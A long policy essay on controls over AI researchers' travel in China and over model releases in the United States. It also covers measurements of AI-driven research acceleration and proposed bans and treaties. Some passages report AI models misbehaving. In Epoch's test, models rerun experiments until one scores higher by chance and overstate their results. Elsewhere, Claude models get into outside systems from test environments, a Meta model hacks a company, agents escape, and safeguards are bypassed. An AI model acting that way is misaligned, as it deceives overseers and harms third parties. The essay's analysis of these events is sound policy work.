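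An update for the Hoover Institution in June 2026 covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. American visa rules or hiring limits could not have stopped them from gaining their skills. But only ten of the 31 people named on all seven papers had such careers, so foreign experience may have mattered more among the core contributors than across the company.

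The update also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's 10% because the two studies sampled different people. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in America and 100 went home, a study of all 1,000 would find that 10% had returned. A study of a Chinese company's authors would find mostly returnees, because few of the 900 who stayed in America would have worked on its papers. Only the first kind of study measures what share of the researchers trained in America stay there.

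American laboratories also depend on Chinese researchers. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants and 7 were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). Meta hand-picked these leading researchers, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary staff. In the broader 2019 sample, 27% of researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 31% in the United States.

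Fewer Chinese researchers may be moving to America now. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of leading authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang think that more Chinese researchers are staying in China from the start. A count of people already in America would not show this change for years.

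### What earlier restrictions did

Three groups of studies measured what happened after the United States made life harder for foreign researchers or admitted fewer of them. None of them covers rules that stop people from leaving, so they are better evidence about American policy than Chinese policy.

In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics over undisclosed links with China. It ended the programme in 2022, after several cases had collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, uses the affiliations on scientific papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and rose faster after 2018. The paper also reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, of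 whom 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving.

The increase in departures cannot all be due to the investigations, because the pandemic began in the same period and Chinese universities were offering better jobs. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, therefore compared ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The effect on arrivals was larger, which is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that most established AI researchers stayed.

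Glennon had earlier studied how companies respond when they cannot get H-1B visas. The yearly limit on most new visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Glennon compared multinational companies that had relied heavily on the visas with those that had not, and also used later years in which a lottery decided which applications the government considered. Companies short of visas hired more people at their foreign offices, particularly in China, India and Canada. For each visa they could not get, they hired about 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. This hiring spread companies' internal methods to offices outside the country, which a visa limit meant to protect technology should prevent.

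The longest-run evidence comes from the US immigration quotas of 1921 and 1924, which sharply cut arrivals from eastern and southern Europe. In *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (2020), Petra Moser and Shmuel San used biographies of more than 80,000 American scientists to identify the fields in which immigrants from those regions had worked, then compared patents in those and other fields before and after the quotas. Scientists in the United States produced about 68% fewer additional patents in the affected fields, and the gap lasted into the 1960s. The study estimates that the country lost more than 1,100 scientists to the quotas.

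The comparison assumes that the two groups of fields would otherwise have developed similarly, which nobody can check over forty years. The quotas were also far broader than any limit on AI staff. But the result suggests that keeping immigrants out loses both their own inventions and some that their colleagues would have made by working with them.

Supporters and opponents of mobility controls both cite the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. Qian applied for American citizenship in 1949, a year before losing his security clearance over alleged Communist links. One part of the American government then ordered his deportation while another kept him in the country, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left for China in 1955 as the two governments negotiated over prisoners, and soon took charge of its missile research. China fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

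People can use Qian's case to argue either that the United States should have kept him in the country or that it should never have driven him away. The case does not show which is right, or how much he mattered. The Soviet Union gave China missiles, drawings and advisers in the late 1950s, and China might have succeeded without him. People also remember Qian because the missile programme worked, and they rarely cite scientists who left and achieved little.

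### Leaving early

A rule against leaving can prompt people it does not yet cover to leave. Suppose a researcher values the option of going abroad later at V and expects it to disappear with probability p. Waiting is worth (1 − p)V. Leaving now is worth V − C, where C is what the researcher loses by going early, such as a promotion. Leaving now is better if V − C > (1 − p)V, which simplifies to C < pV. If V is 100 and C is 30, the researcher leaves once p passes 0.3.

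Leaving early is harder for some people than for others. Suppose 1,000 junior engineers all value the option to leave later at 100, and the drawbacks of leaving now are spread evenly between 20 and 120 on the same scale. If they think the chance of losing the option is 10%, none leaves early. At 30% about 100 leave, and at 50% about 300. A government could therefore add a few names to a list of restricted researchers without visible harm, then lose many people once the list grew enough to worry everyone else. Some of those 300 would have left later anyway, so the loss is smaller than the number of early departures.

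The same reasoning applies to people deciding whether to return. A researcher in California might gain 25 by taking a job in Beijing but value the freedom to leave again at 100. If the chance of losing that freedom is above 25%, the researcher stays in California. Deterring returns could hurt Chinese developers more than early departures do, because returnees such as Yang have founded or led important companies.

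The tighter travel rules reported from China in 2026 should have raised the chance that an engineer who can still travel freely will later be restricted. Because the criteria are secret, engineers cannot tell how large that chance is and may overestimate it. A published rule that covered only a few jobs for a fixed period would give most engineers less reason to hurry to leave.

No one has shown that researchers are leaving China early, and The Straits Times reported it only as a risk. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a prediction by Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Li expected the combination of visa rules, export controls and security reviews to make students and mid-career engineers move less, while elite researchers and founders would still have the contacts and money to move. If Li is right, junior engineers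 may want to leave China earlier but find it harder to get into the United States.

### Whether AI makes researchers less important

The case for restricting researchers' movement weakens if AI can do their work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do one part of that work, choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It used eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model being tested designed the experiments, and a second AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip.

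The researchers recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding agent and computing budget as the model, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that attempt, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert needed 23 hours to reach a given score, the model typically needed about 10. A model run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human one. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores had doubled about every 15 months.

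The test gave every model a problem and, in most cases, a quick and reliable score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two other Claude models roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The test also did not measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. None of the 540 classified model submissions, and none of the human ones, contained a truly new component.

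Epoch AI ran a test that was closer to a whole research project, and the models did much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two models each received 3,000 chip-hours to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results.

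GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had probably learned about the human method in training. It scored higher but still fell short of the original result. This resembles the Soviet experience of having a description but lacking the skill to use it. In another experiment, agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They built the software and ran hundreds of experiments, but struggled to abandon ideas that were not working. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results and rejected both, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

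These results are compatible, because models are already good at improving a known score but worse at deciding what to try and at recognising a failure. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same fields went on to do. Similarly, the agents could find the directions that people were pursuing but were much weaker at turning them into specific approaches. Progress in models may also explain part of the gap between the TasteVal and Epoch AI results, because Opus 5.5 is newer than both models that had not seen the human method.

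If models take over more of the work, secrets are more likely to leak through copied files than through people. Dennis describes a similar, earlier change in biology. When scientists first used PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory needed an unusually skilled technician, but later laboratories could buy a machine. A model that designs good experiments holds some research skill in its weights, and a thief could copy all of it at once. Protecting weights would then matter more, and restricting most engineers' travel would matter less. The few people who choose the problems and catch the models' mistakes might become more valuable, at least until models can do those things too.

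### What nobody can yet measure

Researchers do not know how many people are on China's list, so they cannot calculate what share would otherwise have left. They also cannot observe leaks that the travel rule prevented. If a Chinese method stays unknown abroad for a year, the rule may have protected it, or foreign developers may not have wanted it.

Early departure should be easier to detect, but detecting it requires a large sample and records from before 2026. Suppose 5% of young engineers normally leave China each year and the rule raises this to 8%. In a sample of 100 engineers, 8 departures instead of 5 could easily happen by chance. In a sample of 1,000, a rise from 50 to 80 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, though researchers would still have to separate the rule's effect from that of changes in pay or foreign visa policy. Published papers are a poor record of these moves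 because engineers may change jobs without publishing, and the most secretive companies publish least.

The value of tacit knowledge is just as uncertain. To measure it, researchers would have to compare how soon similar teams reproduced the same result with and without a hire from a leading laboratory. Companies have the necessary records but little reason to share them. Even the judgement that makes some researchers valuable is hard to define. When Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, it estimated that an experienced researcher would choose the proposal the test counted as better only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

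## How the measures tighten as capabilities grow

Since 2024, the American and Chinese governments have moved from mild controls to stricter ones, and lawmakers have proposed even stricter ones. The table lists steps to control model releases in the United States and the movement of people in China, from mildest to strictest. All of its information about China comes from unnamed sources.

| Control on | Step | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main example |
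|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Voluntary access for government testers | Done | Agreements since 2024; order of 2 June 2026 |
| Releases | Requested delay | Done | GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
| Releases | Approval in practice | Done | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 |
| Releases | Approval by statute | Proposed | MONITOR Act |
| Releases | Approval before training or internal use | Proposed | Amodei's outline; SAFE AI Act for internal use |
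| Releases | Limits on the rate of progress | Proposed | SAFE AI Act |
| Releases | Ban | Proposed | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| People | Advice against some trips | Done | China, February 2025 |
| People | Duty to report trips | Done | China, February 2025 |
| People | Exit permission | Done | China, reported in May 2026 |
| People | Extension to families | Done | China, reported in September 2026 |
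| People | Exit permission for American researchers | Hypothetical | None known |

Governments have not taken these steps in order of severity. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which threatened criminal penalties, came two weeks before the mere request to OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for a ban ten weeks before Senator Schiff introduced a bill for ordinary approval.

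### What pushes governments to the next step

Mythos Preview's new hacking capability best explains the June executive order. But capability alone does not explain the letter of 12 June, because OpenAI received no such letter even though its GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview by early May. In China, the advice against travel came about a month after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, so the value of the people who built it may have been one reason for the advice. It cannot be the only reason for restricting their spouses, who do not build models.

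The reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards prompted the letter. Incidents also featured heavily in the case for a ban on superintelligent AI. Sanders's announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems from external testers' environments, and that a Meta model had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. Ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

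Yet the Hugging Face attack produced no binding federal rule, and the White House's next arrangement was an accord that relied on companies to police themselves. The history of American drug law suggests that a binding rule might require serious harm to people first. Congress passed the 1938 drug act after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and tightened it after thalidomide, whereas nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face. An incident also does not explain China's exit permission well, since the reports do not name a leak by a travelling researcher that prompted it.

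Fear of a rival state explains the Chinese measures better. Journalists' sources describe the travel controls as a response to the loss of technology and skilled people. No source shows that release approval caused the travel controls, and American approval probably did not, because Bloomberg reported the travel permission requirement before Trump signed the June order. In the United States, rivalry has mostly worked against a law requiring release approval. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

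Several proposals now cover internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began, because an earlier measure left it out. Controls on movement may have been extended to researchers' families for a similar reason, since a researcher whose family is already abroad has less reason to come home. But gaps in earlier measures cannot explain the first step in either sequence, and legislators can leave a gap open for years. Anderljung and colleagues described the problem of internal use in 2023, and no federal law yet deals with it.

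A combination of these causes fits the record better than any one of them. Growing capability gives officials a reason to worry, and an incident or a rival's move determines when they act. Agencies may then widen the control for administrative convenience. Hoefer expects them to drift towards restricting any model with a sensitive ability, because that test is easier to apply.

### Fixing the next step in advance

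A law can specify in advance what triggers a stricter duty, so that developers can prepare and officials don't have to improvise after an accident. The EU's AI Act does this with its compute threshold. Amodei's outline would instead stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the outline proposes no values for them.

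Belfield describes a phased path in which developers first give notice of training runs and later need permission for them. Three other duties could also become stricter. Security reports could give way to fixed standards for computers, buildings and staff. Reports on data centres could lead to inspections, and sharing test results could lead to a "release gate", where regulators decide whether a developer may deploy a model. The government could stop companies from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips unless they complied.

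The path puts the duties in order but sets no dates or measurable triggers. Each duty tightens "over time" as models become more capable, which leaves later officials with the hardest decision, when to tighten it. The path also assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress, and Belfield accepts that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it. Kaplan's account of how Anthropic trained its 2026 models suggests that such improvements have already happened. The sequence of duties could still be useful, but officials would need a trigger other than compute.

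The SAFE AI Act would give officials the more direct power to limit how fast capabilities grow. To use it, they would have to choose a measure of capability, a permitted rate of growth and a period over which to calculate it. A limit on the yearly rise in a test score would be simple, but developers could hold back results or tune models to score lower. Officials could instead limit something that drives progress, such as the use of a new model to build the next one.

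Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days takes this second approach. An agency could extend the wait, and the developer could use the model for safety work in the meantime. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI reports that Amodei called the company's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

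The effect of a wait depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose building a successor takes 120 days with the old model's help, and the new model would make the work *s* times as fast. With a wait of *w* days, the company works at the old speed for *w* days and at the new speed after that, so the successor takes *w* + (120 − *w*)/*s* days.

| How much the new model speeds up the work | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
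|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 80 days | 85 days | 100 days | 110 days |
| 3 times | 40 days | 49 days | 80 days | 100 days |

The wait delays progress more when the new model is more useful, which is desirable in a rule against runaway progress. But even with a 90-day wait, the successor arrives sooner than it would have with the old model alone. These figures support the claim by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams). The proposed rule also covers only models that are much more capable than their predecessors, so a developer might avoid it by improving a model in small steps.

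### Measuring the speed of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's own safety policy contains a trigger of this kind. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published the most thorough outside attempt to measure that pace at any company.

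METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined test scores, computing use and staffing, including data on unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. They estimated how fast its models' scores had risen since October 2025 and divided that by the earlier rate.

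The table compares this conclusion with other estimates from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Reaches a threshold of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Below 2 | No |
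| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 | Almost |
| Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | No |
| METR, from the index with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Uncertain |
| METR, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the method |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | Uncertain |

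A developer facing a legal limit could dispute almost every part of this measurement. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, a measured doubling would be only about a 1.7-fold increase.

Whether a company passes a threshold can also depend on what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. If total progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic would then pass a threshold for total acceleration but not one for acceleration due to AI. Some employees reported in surveys that they worked up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this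 very weak evidence, partly because individual speedups don't show how much faster the whole company is.

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about when the company came near its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 9 November Anthropic said its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall direction. A law would have to specify which one counts.

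Outsiders cannot resolve these disputes, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. An authority with its own access to the evidence could decide without publishing it, but a rival or a court would then struggle to check the decision.

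Relying on the company to report its own acceleration would be risky. Anthropic has told investors that it did not always recognise past accelerations promptly and may miss future ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Outside experts can also be wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Continuous measurement would need few people. METR's work occupied about two and a half full-time staff, so covering five developers at that intensity would take 12 or 13.

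The law would also need a rule for uncertain results. With METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, an authority that had to prove a doubling could not have acted. The stricter duty would have taken effect if the developer had been required to prove that progress was below the threshold. Placing the burden of proof on the developer makes sense for duties that are easy to reverse, such as extra reporting or a short wait. An order to stop training should require stronger evidence.

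### Bans and limits on research

The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced AI development without first requiring such measurements. The pause would last until a new federal department had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence.

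Sanders and Casar, the sponsors, have described the banned systems in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A developer could more easily argue that its best model falls outside the second description than the first. Both descriptions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

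The bill would make some of researchers' current work a crime. A person who violated the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be forced to dissolve. Casar said the bill would also halt work on AI that replaces humans in developing new AI. Even so, some employees of leading developers support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

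Supporters of a ban doubt that case-by-case approval can work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. This objection is serious, but a ban needs tests too, because someone must decide whether a system is superintelligent. A pause on all advanced training would avoid most of that problem but have much greater drawbacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

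The bill directs the US government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which would partly address that objection. The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and track advanced chips to enforce the limit.

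The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine a limit on computing. If new methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take fewer than 10^24 in a little over two years. Members would therefore outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and inspectors could interview researchers in those fields.

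Verifying compliance with this part would be much harder than counting chips, since a useful experiment may need only a few of them. This part would also ban publication of some ordinary scientific papers, and American courts would probably treat that as a restriction on speech. Belfield's treaty proposal would instead deny advanced chips to countries without a certified system of regulation, and would leave people free to study and publish.

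### How the two controls could interact

Strict approval rules for new models could give a government a new reason to restrict researchers' movement. If a country stopped its developers from training stronger models, some of their engineers might take jobs abroad to continue the work. The government would then have slowed its own companies and helped foreign ones, and officials might ask for the power to stop engineers from leaving. A treaty limiting AI research would create a similar reason, because one experienced team could weaken the treaty by moving to a country that hadn't joined.

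Foreign demand for those engineers may grow. RUSI expects that American access controls will encourage other countries to build their own models, and cites a British industry coalition that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Such projects need people who have managed large training runs, most of whom work in a few places.

Controls in one country can also prompt controls in another. China reportedly issued its travel advice partly out of fear that the United States would detain executives. China's draft export rules use a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as the American rule on model weights that the Trump administration had dropped a year earlier. China may have chosen the figure independently, but each government can cite the other's rules to justify its own.

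Release approval alone would probably not cause such a spiral. Few engineers would emigrate because a product launched 30 days late, and moving would not avoid the review if the law covered every model sold in the country, as the EU's does. The United States also has the chips and the salaries, and most Chinese AI researchers who were working there in 2019 were still there six years later. American courts would probably strike down a general requirement to get permission before leaving the country, and release approval did not prompt Chinese officials to adopt theirs.

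American stem cell research provides a partial test. In 2001 the prominent biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge amid uncertainty about federal funding for work on human embryos, and President Bush restricted that funding the same year. The government did not try to stop scientists from leaving, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the research. But stem cells had little military value, so officials had less reason to keep these scientists than they would have to keep AI researchers.

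A ban or a long pause is therefore the most likely trigger for an interaction between the two measures, because it removes people's work instead of delaying a product. Even then, a government could pay researchers to stay. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe and Japan funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills abroad. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists published in 2005, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber found that about 20% would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and that Western grants made this significantly less likely. AI researchers earn far more, so paying them to stay would cost much more per person. The funding could focus on safety work, which a pause would make more valuable.

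### Ways back down

Governments have already withdrawn several controls. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, and the Manus founders can reportedly travel again. In both cases the authorities first got much of what they wanted, since Anthropic promised closer cooperation and the Manus sale was reversed. An engineer on China's travel list has little to offer in exchange for being taken off it.

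Controls can also become pointless as a technology spreads. In 2000 the United States greatly relaxed its encryption export rules, after years of complaints that foreign companies were selling comparable products. The same reasoning applies to an AI model once anyone can download an equally capable one. Belfield notes that officials intend compute thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only a few frontier models. But if training becomes more efficient, a higher threshold could exempt newer, more dangerous models as well as older ones, so officials should decide which older models to exempt based on capability rather than compute.

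An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a control, but they may simply renew it. The State Department set its restriction on travel to North Korea for one year, then extended it repeatedly. Expiry works better if renewal requires a vote in the legislature or new evidence of danger. If fast progress triggers a stricter duty, the law could end that duty automatically once the measured rate of progress has stayed below the threshold for, say, a year.

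Courts can end a control that officials want to keep, as the Supreme Court did with passport refusals in *Kent v. Dulles*. But lawsuits are slow, and a government can avoid a ruling by withdrawing the control first. The Commerce Department did this, whether or not it meant to, after Legion LegalTech sued. No court has therefore ruled on the department's claimed power over online models, and officials could use it again.

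Agreements between rivals could reduce the fear behind many of these measures. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it would not restrict anything.

The Cold War offers a precedent for loosening travel controls by agreement. The Soviet Union had long refused to let many people emigrate because they had supposedly learned state secrets at work. In January 1989, it joined the United States and 33 other countries in adopting a document in Vienna that said travel restrictions imposed for national security should be as short as possible and not arbitrary. A person refused permission could have the decision reviewed within six months and at regular intervals after that.
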